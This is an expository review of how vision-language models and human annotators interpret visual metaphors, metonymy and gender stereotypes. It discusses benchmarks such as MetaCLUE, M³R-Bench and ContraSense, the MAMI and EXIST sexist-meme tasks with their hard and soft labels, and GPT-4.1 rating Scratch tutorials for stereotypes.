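A hypothetical poster for a steak restaurant shows a woman from the side, with dotted lines dividing her body as on a butcher's chart and labels such as "rump" and "loin". The slogan is "Prime cuts every Friday". A viewer has to take four steps to understand the poster and can go wrong at any of them.

The viewer must first notice that butcher's labels don't belong on a person. Someone might miss the metaphor by taking the lines for tattoos or a surgeon's markings. The opposite mistake is to find a metaphor where there isn't one. A photograph of a woman buying steak shows a woman and meat but doesn't present her as meat.

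Next, the viewer has to identify the target and the source. *M³R-Bench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had annotators check the direction of the metaphor by asking whether the target "is represented or understood as" the source. The woman is represented as meat, so she is the target and meat is the source. But the restaurant sells steak, and a viewer could reasonably read the poster the other way round, with steak as tempting as a woman's body. Naming the target and source too abstractly, as "femininity" and "consumption", is also a mistake.

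The third step is to choose which property of meat the metaphor uses. Meat is red, perishable, nourishing and dead, and butchers cut it into parts for other people's use. The labels indicate that the cutting is the relevant property. A viewer who chose "nourishing" would read the poster as an odd compliment, and one who chose "dead" might see a threat.

Finally, the viewer has to infer the attitude behind the poster. The slogan presents the comparison as something to enjoy, but a viewer who interpreted everything else correctly could still mistake the poster for satire.

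If a viewer gets each of the four steps right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the whole reading is right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

### Metonymy and conventional symbols

Visual metonymy evokes an idea through something associated with it. In *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy*, Ghosh, Liu and Jiang (2026) give the example of a canvas and a paintbrush that evoke an artist. The brush and the artist belong to the same area of life, whereas a metaphor connects two different areas. One picture can contain several cues to the same idea, such as a courtroom, a gavel and a gown that together suggest a judge.

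Some familiar gender symbols work by metonymy, while others rely on convention or on a metaphor that people already know from language.

| Symbol | How it works | What the viewer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | Convention | That people in this culture associate pink with girls |
| Apron | Metonymy for housework | That people wear aprons to cook and clean, and whom others expect to do it |
| Pedestal | Metaphor that likens a woman to a statue | That people admire a statue, but it can't move or act |
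| Glass ceiling | Drawing of a verbal metaphor | The English phrase for an unseen barrier to promotion |

A viewer who doesn't know the phrase "glass ceiling" may see only an office worker under a skylight. Detecting an object is also not enough to determine what it symbolises, because that depends on the scene. An apron suggests coffee when a barista wears it, but on a woman at a home cooker it may suggest housework or may only be there to protect her clothes.

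### Criticism that uses the same symbols

An artist can't criticise a stereotype without evoking it. A cartoonist who objects to the idea that housework is women's work needs readers to recognise that idea, and an apron can quickly evoke it. An advertisement for floor cleaner can use the same apron to make it seem natural that women do the housework.

Drawings of the glass ceiling show how a detector could mistake criticism of sexism for sexism. They typically put a woman below the glass and men above it, so a coder using Goffman's relative size would record that the men are higher. But the artist arranged them that way to protest against the inequality. A program that counted aprons, pedestals and women in low positions might make the same mistake and rate a feminist magazine as more sexist than a catalogue of kitchen equipment.

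Sometimes the drawing contains clues to the attitude, such as apron strings in the form of chains. In other cases the clues are all outside it. Suppose that two other organisations reuse the butcher's chart without changing a line:

- A charity against street harassment adds "This is how he looks at her". The woman is still the target and meat the source, but the poster now condemns the comparison.
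- An animal-rights group adds "They have bodies too". Now the animals are the target, and the woman is the source of the property, a body that can suffer.

A program that received only the drawing would have to classify all three posters the same way. With the captions, it could at least distinguish the restaurant's poster from the charity's. The animal-rights poster would remain difficult because it criticises the treatment of animals but still displays a woman's body as cuts of meat. A good cause doesn't make a portrayal harmless, just as Mondelez's wish to reverse a stereotype didn't excuse its advertisement with the two fathers.

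### MetaCLUE

*MetaCLUE* (Akula, Driscoll and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt by Google researchers to test computers on visual metaphors systematically. Five annotators judged whether each of 8,480 advertisements contained a metaphor, and at least three said yes for 5,061. Annotators then wrote five sentences for each image in a fixed form that names the target, the property and the source, such as "Killing trees is as harmful as killing wildlife". Other annotators removed the bad ones.

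The best classifier separated metaphorical advertisements from literal ones with 81% accuracy. It was only 67% accurate at separating metaphorical advertisements from symbolic ones that were not metaphorical, where guessing would be about 52% accurate.

Without extra training, the largest version of CLIP picked the right sentence for an image from 50 candidates 77% of the time when the wrong sentences came from other advertisements. Its accuracy fell to 52% when the wrong sentences differed only in the metaphor's target (the thing being described) and to 40% when they differed only in its source (the thing the target is compared to). CLIP could often match the product in the picture without identifying what the picture compared it to.

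In the most revealing test, the models chose between the correct sentence and the same sentence with target and source swapped. CLIP was right 43% of the time, and none of the models reached the 50% expected from guessing. Models like these would not help determine whether a poster compares a woman to meat or the reverse.

Akula and colleagues mention in a footnote that some of the advertisements may perpetuate harmful stereotypes, including gender stereotypes. They annotated what each advertisement compares, but not whether the comparison is a harmful stereotype.

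### Testing metonymy

Ghosh and colleagues built their test from 2,000 generated pictures of 1,000 mostly abstract concepts. A language model listed objects associated with a concept and described a scene that contained some of them, and Stable Diffusion drew the scene. For each picture, the model being tested chooses from four concepts. For a picture of an old man beside an hourglass with a child inside it, the choices are "age", "recuperation", "contentment" and "disability".

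People were right 86.9% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the best model, InternVL3-78B, and 65.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also sorted a sample of 250 answers by the kind of association.

| Association | Example | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | A dove for peace | 76.3% | 92.1% |
| Cultural | Objects from Japanese culture for Japan | 66.6% | 88.3% |
| Contextual | A pointer, projector and whiteboard for teaching | 54.5% | 75.2% |

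Contextual associations are the hardest for a program to interpret because the same objects could suggest several things. A projector and a whiteboard, for example, fit a business meeting as well as a lesson. An apron is also a contextual association, so a program is likely to have more trouble with it than with a dove.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that metonymic pictures can reinforce stereotypes, for example about countries. To interpret a picture that uses an apron to represent a housewife, a model must have learned that people associate the two. The same learned association might raise its score on a test of metonymy and lower its score on a test of bias, even though learning a stereotype is different from applying it to a woman in a photograph.

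### MetaphorStar and the meaning of 58%

In *MetaphorStar*, Zhang, Niu and Li (2026) asked models to mark statements about a picture's content and implied meaning as true or false. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 58%, and the paper's own model, MetaphorStar-32B, scored 74%.

Gemini's score of 58% on true-or-false questions is probably much better than guessing, because a picture seems to count only if the model judges all its statements correctly. The test has 50 pictures, and every score is a multiple of 2%. One older model scored 0%, which would be almost impossible if each of the 492 statements counted separately. With about ten statements per picture and independent mistakes, 58% would mean that Gemini judged roughly 95% of the statements correctly. Some of those statements concern only what is visible, so even that figure doesn't measure understanding of metaphor alone. The gap between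 the two models is eight pictures.

On multiple-choice questions about the implied meaning, Gemini scored 76% and MetaphorStar-32B 78%. The researchers also asked open questions and had a language model grade the answers. One version of their system got 28% of the multiple-choice questions right but received a higher grade for its open answers than a version that got 74% right. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the grader had mistaken long, sometimes contradictory answers for deep ones. An automatic grader could likewise give a high grade to a rambling account of the butcher's chart.

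### The newest results

Jiang and colleagues tested newer models on 1,000 image-text pairs from advertisements and social media, 510 of them metaphorical. A model had to decide whether each pair contained a metaphor, name the metaphor's target and source, and judge whether the overall attitude was positive, neutral or negative. The last column shows how often it got everything right.

| Model | Metaphor or not | Attitude | Everything right |
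|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.3% | 75.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 75.5% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.9% | 75.0% | 12.4% |
| The researchers' own model | – | – | 37.9% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose difficult pairs. Five models, including GPT-5.5, labelled a larger collection, and the researchers kept the pairs on which no three models agreed about everything. A more typical set of advertisements would be easier.

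On the first question, the models mainly erred by reporting metaphors where there were none. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that GPT-5.5 recognised about 90% of the metaphors but also reported one in about 72% of the pairs that had none. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were about 99% and 95%. A bias detector that made the same error would report insulting comparisons in ordinary pictures.

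When a pair contains no metaphor, "none" is the right answer for both the target and the source. A program that never reported a metaphor but judged attitudes as well as GPT-5.5 would therefore get about 37% of the pairs completely right (0.49 × 0.757), assuming its accuracy on attitude was the same for pairs with and without a metaphor. That is twice GPT-5.5's score in the last column and almost equal to that of the researchers' specially trained model. The specialised model is more useful, though, because it identifies many metaphors.

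The most common cause in a sample of 100 mistakes by GPT-4o was relying on the text and ignoring the picture (43 cases). A model that did this with the steak poster might read "Prime cuts every Friday" and report an offer on steak without mentioning the woman. In 26 cases, the model named abstract themes instead of the things compared. The researchers give the example of a solar farm presented as a flowing river, for which a model might answer "low-carbon development" and "environmental protection". Answering "objectification" for the butcher's chart would count as the same kind of mistake, although an auditor might find it more useful than "woman" and "meat". Another 21 mistakes came from misreading the picture.

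Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MetaphorVU*, muted 860 short videos and deleted their subtitles to remove the text problem. In one video, pigs in tailcoats at a banquet stand for the ruling class. Models wrote an interpretation of each video, and another model graded it from 0 to 100 against a reference. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 63.8 and GPT-5 63.7, while people averaged 83.4 on a sample of 100 videos. GPT-5 came closest to people on videos that conveyed their meaning through atmosphere, such as colour and lighting (76.3 against 87.5). The gap was much larger when the meaning depended on cause and effect between shots (45 against 72).

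In more than 80% of the failures that Li and colleagues analysed, the models linked what was visible to the wrong idea. They usually recognised the pigs, the tailcoats and the banquet. A model that failed this way on the steak poster would describe the woman, the lines and the labels correctly but miss the comparison.

### Seeing what is usual

A model that describes a picture correctly may have relied on what such pictures usually contain rather than on the picture itself. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, built the ContraSense benchmark to distinguish between the two. It has 4,698 generated pictures that contradict common sense, such as a black banana or a cat towering over a city. Each comes with six multiple-choice questions, and a model's score for the picture is its lowest score on any of them, so one wrong answer means failing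 that picture.

GPT-4.1, the best of the eight models tested, scored 60.0% on the strange pictures and 86.1% on ordinary ones. People scored 96.0% on the strange pictures. All eight models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

When Lin and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise, the models still correctly answered about 95% of the commonsense questions about the ordinary pictures, but did far worse on questions about the anomalies in the strange ones. This shows that the ordinary questions hardly needed a picture, though models may still use a picture when they have one. Sasse and colleagues found the same flaw in some bias benchmarks.

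The results for separate questions are more relevant to metaphor. On selected questions that directly involved something unusual, GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether an object was counterintuitive only 31% of the time, but it chose the right description of the anomaly from a list 72% of the time. It seems easier for a model to recognize an anomaly from a description than to notice one without it.

This may seem to conflict with the finding that newer models report too many metaphors, but the prompts could explain part of the difference. Jiang's prompt mentioned a possible metaphor, which may have made the models more likely to report one. An auditor who asks "Is this woman being compared to something?" may get too many false alarms, but a plain description of the image may leave out the dotted lines.

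Models' tendency to assume what is usual instead of relying on what the image shows has already caused gender errors in simpler pictures, as when models attributed a woman's action to the man next to her. In a gendered metaphor, the same tendency could make a model miss the incongruity that the viewer is supposed to notice. ContraSense doesn't test this directly, since it covers neither metaphors nor gender, and an unusual object such as a black banana need not symbolize anything.

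### Recognising, explaining and judging

These benchmarks test different abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

| Ability | Question about the butcher's chart | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that a picture is figurative | Does the chart contain a metaphor? | Akula and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues |
| Stating its meaning | What does it liken the woman to, and in what respect? | Akula and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; for metonymy, Ghosh and colleagues |
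| Judging whether the meaning is biased | Does the poster demean women? | None of these |

None of the main results separate gendered metaphors from the rest, so they don't show whether models have even the first two abilities when the metaphor is gendered. A model might do better on gendered metaphors than on others because many are clichés, or it might do worse because safety training makes it reluctant to describe them.

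The attitude labels in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark do not measure bias. A favourable picture is labelled positive, a sales message without a clear feeling is labelled neutral, and criticism or a warning is labelled negative. The restaurant's poster would therefore be positive or neutral, and the charity's poster against harassment would be negative. A program that used negative attitude as a sign of sexism would flag the charity's poster but not the restaurant's.

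Research on metaphor and research on objectification have also developed separately. *Looking Beyond the Obvious*, a survey by Mago, Mettes and Rudinac (2025), lists MetaCLUE under visual metaphors and the film dataset ObyGaze12 under visual narrative. Collections of sexist memes are labelled for bias, but they were not designed to test each step of reading a metaphor.

A test of the third ability could use sets like the three posters, in which the drawing stays the same but the caption or publisher changes. It could also include a man's body with the same lines and labels. If a model classified every version the same way, it would probably be responding to the butcher's chart and not to how the chart was used.

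### Can a caption state the meaning?

Most of these benchmarks assume that a sentence can state what a visual metaphor means. This assumption fits conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out in 1980. In their theory, a metaphor maps one area of thought onto another, and a picture is one way to express that mapping. Jiang and colleagues base their labels on this theory.

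The philosopher Michalle Gal disagrees. She argues that a metaphor consists of a target, a source and emergent properties. The emergent properties arise only when someone combines the target and source in a particular composition. One example is a building in the shape of a ship. Nobody's idea of a ship or a building includes a ship made of cement, so nobody could have derived it from the two concepts in advance. Gal thinks composition works most powerfully in visual media, so she treats visual metaphors as the model for all others, including verbal ones.

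If a second artist drew the woman as a carcass on a hook, the caption "Women are as consumable as meat" would fit both that drawing and the butcher's chart. But the chart is tidy and businesslike, while the carcass would be violent, and viewers might find one much more demeaning than the other. A longer caption could mention the difference, but only because its writer had already seen it in the composition, which supports Gal's argument.

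A defender of captions can reply that people caption ordinary photographs usefully even though no sentence captures everything in them. Some readings are also plainly worse than others. "Women are as nourishing as meat", for example, misses the point of the chart even if no perfect caption exists. Gal's argument is therefore much stronger against the idea of a single correct caption than against using captions at all.

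The benchmarks also give some reason to doubt single answers. Jiang and colleagues had annotators keep only the most prominent target and source, but acknowledge that one picture may contain several. Their three annotators agreed completely on 693 of the 1,000 pairs, even though they could see the models' suggestions. Li and colleagues excluded any video in which one of three annotators saw no definite metaphor, which makes the answers more reliable but removes many of the videos people would disagree about.

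Gal's objection may apply less to metonymy. Ghosh and colleagues found that a realistic picture and a highly stylised one could evoke the same concept despite very different compositions. They concede, however, that a picture can evoke several plausible concepts. People chose the "wrong" answer for a quarter of the contextual pictures, but some of those answers may have been reasonable readings.

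MetaCLUE partly solved this by accepting any of several sentences for each image. A further improvement would be to show many people a range of readings and record the share of people who accept each one, as with soft labels. A model would then lose fewer points for choosing the second most popular reading of the butcher's chart than for interpreting it as a symbol of nourishment.

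## Sexist memes and the disagreement among their annotators

Researchers who study sexist memes have had several people label each meme, and some have kept all the labels. A meme here is a picture with text added on top, usually as a joke. Much of this work comes from shared tasks, in which organisers release a labelled collection, many teams build detectors for it, and the organisers score the detectors on memes they held back.

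### MAMI

*SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2022) describes Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification (MAMI), a task that attracted more than 400 participants. The organisers gathered memes from Twitter, Reddit and meme websites, partly by searching anti-feminist forums and hashtags such as #girlfriend. They released 10,000 memes for training and 1,000 for testing, and half of each set was misogynous.

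Three crowd workers judged whether each meme was misogynous. If they thought so, they chose one or more of four types of misogyny.

| Type | What it covers | Share of misogynous memes, training | Share of misogynous memes, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaming | Insults about a woman's body or behaviour | 25% | 29% |
| Stereotype | Fixed ideas about women's roles or character | 56% | 70% |
| Objectification | Treating a woman as an object | 44% | 70% |
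| Violence | Showing or encouraging violence against women | 19% | 31% |

Each meme received the label that at least two of three annotators chose. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.58 on whether a meme was misogynous and 0.34 on the types of misogyny. Annotators also rated how misogynous a meme was, from one to three stars, but the teams received only yes/no labels.

The best detector scored a macro-F1 of 0.834 for misogyny, and the runner-up scored 0.794. Three teams tied at 0.731 for identifying the type of misogyny, measured by an average F1 that gives common types more weight. The team that came third in detection had labelled some of the test memes by hand and added them to its training data, so its score of 0.778 isn't a fair test of its method.

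A detector that scored 0.834 on the test would also be less precise where misogynous memes are rarer. It could reach that score by correctly classifying 90% of misogynous memes and 77% of the others. If only 50 memes in 1,000 were misogynous, it would flag 45 of them along with about 219 others, so only 17% of the memes it flagged would be misogynous.

False alarms were already the main problem in the test. At least half the teams misclassified 220 of the 500 harmless memes, but 46 of the 500 misogynous ones. Fersini and colleagues examined 109 harmless memes that at least three quarters of the teams had flagged. About 38% contained terms such as "kitchen", "dishwasher" or "make me a sandwich", and 31% showed close-ups of women. Seven used a familiar sexist phrase or scene but reversed its message, and others expressed feminist ideas.

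This suggests that many systems relied on trigger words and stock images. The evidence would be stronger if the organisers had also counted the same features in harmless memes that the systems classified correctly, because the search terms made women and kitchens common throughout the collection.

Some of the systems' apparent errors may have been correct. Systems often found a stereotype in memes about men in the kitchen when the annotators had not. Fersini and colleagues acknowledge that some memes labelled free of stereotypes could be examples of benevolent sexism, which praises women for filling traditional roles. They kept the annotators' labels because they thought these reflected majority opinion. The scores don't show whether the systems detected subtle prejudice or only recognised a kitchen.

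MAMI is still in use. *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* (2026) tests models on 200 of its memes. A newer challenge, CC-MMD, applies the same yes/no question to memes from Indian, Chinese and Western contexts.

### How EXIST collects six opinions

EXIST, short for "sEXism Identification in Social neTworks", began in 2021 with text and added memes in 2024. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (*Overview of EXIST 2024*, 2024) found the memes by searching Google Images for 250 English and Spanish terms. Six crowd workers labelled each meme, one for each combination of two genders and three age groups (18–22, 23–45, and 46 or over). The organisers released all six answers, along with the annotators' education, ethnicity and country of residence.

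Annotators answered up to three questions about each meme:

1. Is it sexist?
2. If so, is the author's intention direct (to express or encourage sexism) or judgemental (to condemn it)?
3. Which of five types applies: ideology and inequality, stereotyping and dominance, objectification, sexual violence, or misogyny and non-sexual violence?

A meme that criticises sexism also counts as a "yes" to the first question. Flagging a feminist cartoon about housework would therefore be correct in EXIST but a false alarm in MAMI. The second question distinguishes such a cartoon from the sexist material it criticises.

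The annotators often disagreed. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes with Eye-Tracking, Heart Rate* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28 for detection, about 0.19 for intention, and 0.10 for misogyny and non-sexual violence, the type with the least agreement. If about half of all answers were "sexist", a kappa of 0.28 means two annotators gave the same answer about 64% of the time. The equivalent figure for MAMI is 79%. MAMI's question was narrower and some of its memes came from openly hostile forums, so its higher agreement doesn't show that its annotators were more careful.

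### Four votes to two

Suppose a meme shows a smiling man washing dishes, with the caption "Husband of the year". Four of six annotators call it sexist because it treats a man's housework as exceptional, while the other two see a harmless joke.

EXIST gives a meme a single verdict, or hard label, only if more than three of the six annotators agree, so this meme is labelled "sexist". A meme that all six found sexist gets the same label. The hard label leaves out the two dissenting votes, so it doesn't show that this meme is more debatable than the unanimous one. If the vote is three to three, the organisers leave the meme out of this part of the evaluation. For the types of sexism, two votes out of six are enough, so a meme can be labelled as objectifying women even though four annotators didn't think it did.

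The soft label keeps the proportions, 0.67 for "sexist" and 0.33 for "not sexist". Suppose one detector gives the meme a 0.67 probability of being sexist and another gives it 1.0. With a threshold of 0.5, both classify it as sexist, which matches the hard label. But the first predicts a four-to-two split among the annotators, while the second predicts a unanimous vote.

EXIST measures this difference with a version of the Information Contrast Measure (ICM). It first assigns an information content (IC) to each level of agreement:

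IC = −log₂(share of memes with at least that level of agreement)

Rare levels carry more information. The organisers estimate the share from a normal curve fitted to the annotators' votes. The score for one meme is then

ICM = 2 × IC(detector) + 2 × IC(annotators) − 3 × IC(both combined)

where "both combined" takes the higher of the two levels for each category. To simplify, consider only the category "sexist", and suppose that its average share of the vote is 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A level of 0.67 then has an IC of about 1.5, and a level of 1.0 has about 3.9.

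| Detector's output | Calculation | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 − 3 × 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 2 × 3.9 + 2 × 1.5 − 3 × 3.9 | −0.9 |

The organisers rescale the results so that a perfect forecast scores 1 and an output with no information scores 0. On that scale, the first detector would score 1 for this meme and the second about 0.2. A score of 0.5 means that the ICM is zero, not that half the answers were right.

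### Results from 2024 to 2026

The table gives rescaled soft scores for memes. The 2024 and 2025 figures are the highest in each task. The 2026 figures are for the system in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues, 2026). It came first for type and fourth for the other two tasks, so the winning scores in those two were at least as high.

| Edition | Detection | Intention | Type |
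|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.453 | 0.368 | 0.246 |
| 2025 | 0.511 | 0.326 | 0.247 |
| 2026 | 0.537 (fourth) | 0.429 (fourth) | 0.347 (first) |

The organisers reused the memes, so the scores are broadly comparable across years, but the number of entries differed greatly. *Overview of EXIST 2025*, by Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, lists 66 entries across the three meme tasks. Only five competed for the soft score on intention, which may explain the drop that year. In 2026, when the organisers dropped text posts and kept memes and TikTok videos, the EXIST website reported 939 entries for memes. More attempts on the same test memes tend to raise the best score even if the methods don't improve.

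With hard labels, the highest F1 for detection rose from 0.764 in 2024 to 0.781 in 2025. A system that flagged every meme would have scored 0.682, since slightly more than half the test memes were sexist by majority vote. The gains were larger for the harder questions, with the highest macro-F1 rising from 0.476 to 0.563 for intention and from 0.445 to 0.576 for type.

Predicting the majority label and predicting how annotators split seem to be partly separate skills. In 2024, GPT-4 had the best hard-label score in detection without any training on the memes, while smaller language models trained on the soft labels had the best soft-label score. Fasulo's system ranked fourth in detection by soft-label score but 14th by hard-label score, though the team hadn't tuned its threshold for the hard labels.

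That system turns each meme into a vector with a Google model, Gemini Embedding 2, and trains only a small network on those vectors. The network estimates the probability that annotators call the meme sexist, then the probability of each intention among those who do, and multiplies the two. Suppose that three of the four people who objected to the dishwashing meme called its intention direct and one called it judgemental. A perfect output would be 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.50 for direct, 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17 for judgemental and 0.33 for not sexist.

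The 2026 edition also supplied recordings of brain activity, eye movements and heart rate from people looking at the memes. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes with Eye-Tracking, Heart Rate* presents such recordings as a way to find "a more objective signal of perception". Fasulo and colleagues tested the brain recordings and found no significant linear difference between memes that the majority judged sexist and the rest. They found a statistically significant but negligible difference for intention. They didn't test the other signals or more complex patterns. Grouping memes by majority vote may also have weakened the test, because it could count a viewer's response as a reaction to sexism even if that viewer saw nothing wrong with the meme.

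Even a clear signal would show only that a particular viewer reacted, perhaps to the violence in the picture or to a joke they liked, so it wouldn't settle an argument about a meme.

### Error or information?

MAMI's majority vote discards dissenting answers. This is reasonable in part because an annotator may miss a word, misunderstand the instructions or not know the slang, and these mistakes don't show who finds the meme offensive. Clearer definitions and training can reduce them. The experts who labelled film scenes, for example, traced most of their disagreements to scenes that someone had overlooked.

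Plaza and colleagues argue instead that disagreements are "not noise, but valuable signals" of how subjective sexism is. If women object to a meme and men don't, training all annotators to give the men's answer would raise kappa but hide the women's objections. Soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer, also separate measurement from decisions. A platform could remove memes that most people find sexist and add a warning to those that a third find sexist. With majority labels, it couldn't distinguish the second group from memes that nobody finds sexist.

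Some of the disagreement is noise and some reflects the annotators' views, but a single round of labelling can't show how much of each there is. Asking the same annotators again a few weeks later could help to separate them. Answers that change are probably noise, while stable differences between people are more likely to reflect their views. The EXIST organisers themselves seem to accept that training can be useful. When they added TikTok videos in 2025, they replaced crowd workers with trained students, who worked in pairs of one woman and one man.

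A soft label based on six people is also a rough estimate. If exactly half of all potential annotators would call a meme sexist, six chosen at random would still produce at least four "yes" votes, and therefore a label of 0.67 or higher, 34% of the time. A detector that predicts 0.5 for such a meme might be closer to public opinion than one that matches the label.

### Does an annotator's gender predict the label?

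Neither project's overviews give a figure for memes. MAMI's organisers asked annotators for their gender but didn't analyse it. Citing their own earlier work, Plaza and colleagues say that perceptions of sexism depend strongly on a person's demographic and cultural background, but they don't say how much of this is due to gender.

EXIST's text tasks provide some indirect evidence. The team with the best soft scores in 2024 gave its system the annotators' gender, age and ethnicity, and the organisers report that teams using such information improved at identifying types of sexism. This suggests that annotators' backgrounds help to predict their labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of gender, and the results are for tweets. In the image-search study by Wang and colleagues, only women clearly rated stereotypical mistakes as more harmful than neutral ones. This also points to a modest effect,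 but the study concerns a different kind of material.

EXIST's design would make the effect easy to measure. Three women and three men label each meme, so a four-to-two vote has 15 possible pairs of dissenters. If gender made no difference, both dissenters would be men in 20% of these votes (three of the 15 pairs), both would be women in another 20%, and the remaining 60% would have one of each. The vote on the dishwashing meme alone therefore can't show whether gender mattered, even if both dissenters are men. But if both were men in 40% of all four-to-two votes, gender would clearly matter.

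Hard and soft labels both omit which annotators judged a meme sexist. If all three women call a meme sexist and all three men don't, the vote is a tie and EXIST excludes the meme from its hard-label evaluation. The soft label is 0.5, the same as if the annotators had split by age or by chance. Only the individual answers show that the split follows gender, and a detector can get a perfect soft score without predicting that.

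### What memes can't show about wordless pictures

EXIST's organisers removed images without text from the collection, so the results are weak evidence about photographs or illustrations without words. In 2024, Plaza and colleagues found that text-only systems generally did better on memes than systems that also processed the image. But the team with the top hard-label results used GPT-4 to interpret the images.

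Among MAMI's simplest detectors, one that used only the text had a macro-F1 of 0.639, and one that used only the image had 0.640. Guessing would give about 0.5. The image-only detector must have used some useful signal in the images, but this could have been a familiar meme format or a type of photograph that people often pair with sexist jokes.

Some memes can be understood only by reading the text and image together. In one from MAMI, neither the text nor the object in the picture is offensive, but the object's shape gives the words a sexual meaning. Only six of the 65 teams classified it correctly. In other memes, the caption makes most of the meaning explicit, including parts that viewers of a wordless visual metaphor would have to infer.

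A meme's label applies to its picture and caption together. If a stock photograph of a woman at a cooker appears in 50 memes and 45 have sexist captions, a detector may learn that the photograph is a sign of sexism. It would then flag the same photograph in a recipe book. To find out what the picture contributes, researchers could show one group of annotators the complete memes and another group the same pictures with the text removed. If five in six people objected to a meme but only one in six objected to its picture alone, most of the sexism would come from the words.

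## Vision-language models applying a stereotype codebook

Researchers can give a vision-language model the same codebook as human coders and compare their answers item by item. This is more informative than one score for the whole picture because it shows which rules the model can apply. Few studies have done this for gender stereotypes, and one of the most detailed examines programming lessons for children rather than photographs.

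### Programming tutorials

Scratch is a programming language in which children join blocks of code to control characters. Graßl, Fein and Fraser (2025) collected 73 Scratch tutorials for beginners in *Detecting Gender Stereotypes in Scratch Programming Tutorials*. Six people with a background in computing education looked at each tutorial on its website, rated it on 18 criteria, such as whether female and male characters are equally active, and judged whether it was aimed at girls, aimed at boys, or gender-inclusive.

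OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received the code as text, the creator's description, images of the sprites and a screenshot of the stage at the start. The human raters could run the program, but the model had to work out from the code what the program would do, so poor vision can't explain all of its mistakes.

The experts identified 14 tutorials as stereotyped, nine aimed at girls and five at boys. GPT-4.1 flagged only two when it gave a verdict without the criteria. The study reports no kappa between the model and the experts, but the following table can be derived from its results.

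| | Experts: stereotyped | Experts: inclusive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 flags | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 does not flag | 13 | 58 |

The model agreed with the experts on 59 of the 73 tutorials (81%), but its Cohen's kappa was only about 0.08. It found 7% of the stereotyped tutorials, and its F1 was 0.13, whereas flagging every tutorial would have scored 0.32. When the prompt included the criteria, the model flagged nothing, which left agreement at 81% but reduced kappa to 0.

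GPT-4.1 correctly flagged only one tutorial, which was about a dancing ballerina. It missed *Dress Up Tera*, in which children choose clothes and accessories for a character, although the experts gave that tutorial the highest stereotype score. Its explanation was that Tera had no gendered features, such as eyelashes, and that the clothes were neutral. It also missed *Clone Wars*, a space shooter, classifying it as inclusive despite giving it a worse score than the experts did (4.2 against 3.8) on the criterion about presenting programming as more than games and competition.

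The false alarm was *Find the Clone*, in which the player searches for a character chosen at random from a diverse group. Graßl and colleagues suggest that the random choice made it harder for the model to recognise the task as gender-neutral.

The model's ratings were generally closest to the experts' on characters, sexist language and aggression. The two differed more on whether a theme would appeal to both girls and boys, which depends on what the child does in the program as well as who appears in it.

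The experts also disagreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.578 for the verdict and 0.314 for the criteria. People can agree that *Dress Up Tera* is aimed at girls without agreeing on which of 18 rules it breaks. The rating scale may also have lowered the kappa for the criteria, because Fleiss' kappa treats ratings of 1 and 2 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5.

Two of the six raters, both women, found more implicit stereotypes than the other four, who mostly noticed explicit features such as gendered colours. Gender alone doesn't explain this, because two of those four were also women. In a later part of the study, the two women who noticed the subtlest bias had experience of analysing stereotypes. A majority vote could discard the observations that such experience makes possible, whereas soft labels would keep them.

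### Five answers from one model

Graßl and colleagues ran each prompt five times and treated the results as five raters. On the criteria, GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.706, more than twice the experts' 0.314. The experts' kappa measures agreement among six people, but the model's measures only how consistently one model answers the same question. A mistake that comes from its training will probably appear in all five answers, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 was the better coder.

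With the criteria in the prompt, the model's verdicts had a consistency of 0.992, but it found none of the 14 stereotyped tutorials. High consistency is therefore not evidence that a model can detect stereotypes, since a program that always printed "inclusive" would be perfectly consistent and would also miss all 14.

The 0.992 can't be an ordinary Fleiss' kappa, either. When nearly all answers are the same, the agreement expected by chance is close to 1, so a single differing answer can lower kappa to about 0. The study seems to have fixed chance agreement at one third because there were three possible verdicts.

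That formula also reproduces the study's figure of 0.881 for six educators who judged 16 tutorials written by GPT-4.1. The educators answered "inclusive" in 92 of 96 cases, assuming that one vote missing from the published table was also "inclusive". The ordinary Fleiss' kappa for those votes would be about 0.02. If the experts' 0.578 comes from the same formula, their ordinary kappa would be lower too.

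Repeating a prompt is still useful because a model that gives different answers about the same picture must be wrong some of the time. Low consistency therefore rules out high accuracy, though a consistent model can also be inaccurate.

### Sexualisation in TikTok videos

In the master's thesis *Scalable Content Analysis of Social Media Videos Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (University of Padua, 2025–26), Gorni Silvestrini tested a codebook for sexualisation that two psychologists had adapted from scales for magazine covers. The thesis evaluates the multimodal model on only three of the codebook's ten items: clothing, touch and pose.

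Two psychologists separately coded 50 randomly chosen videos, then agreed on a final score for each item. If the level changed during a video, they recorded the highest. The model, Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, received the codebook and up to 90 frames from each video.

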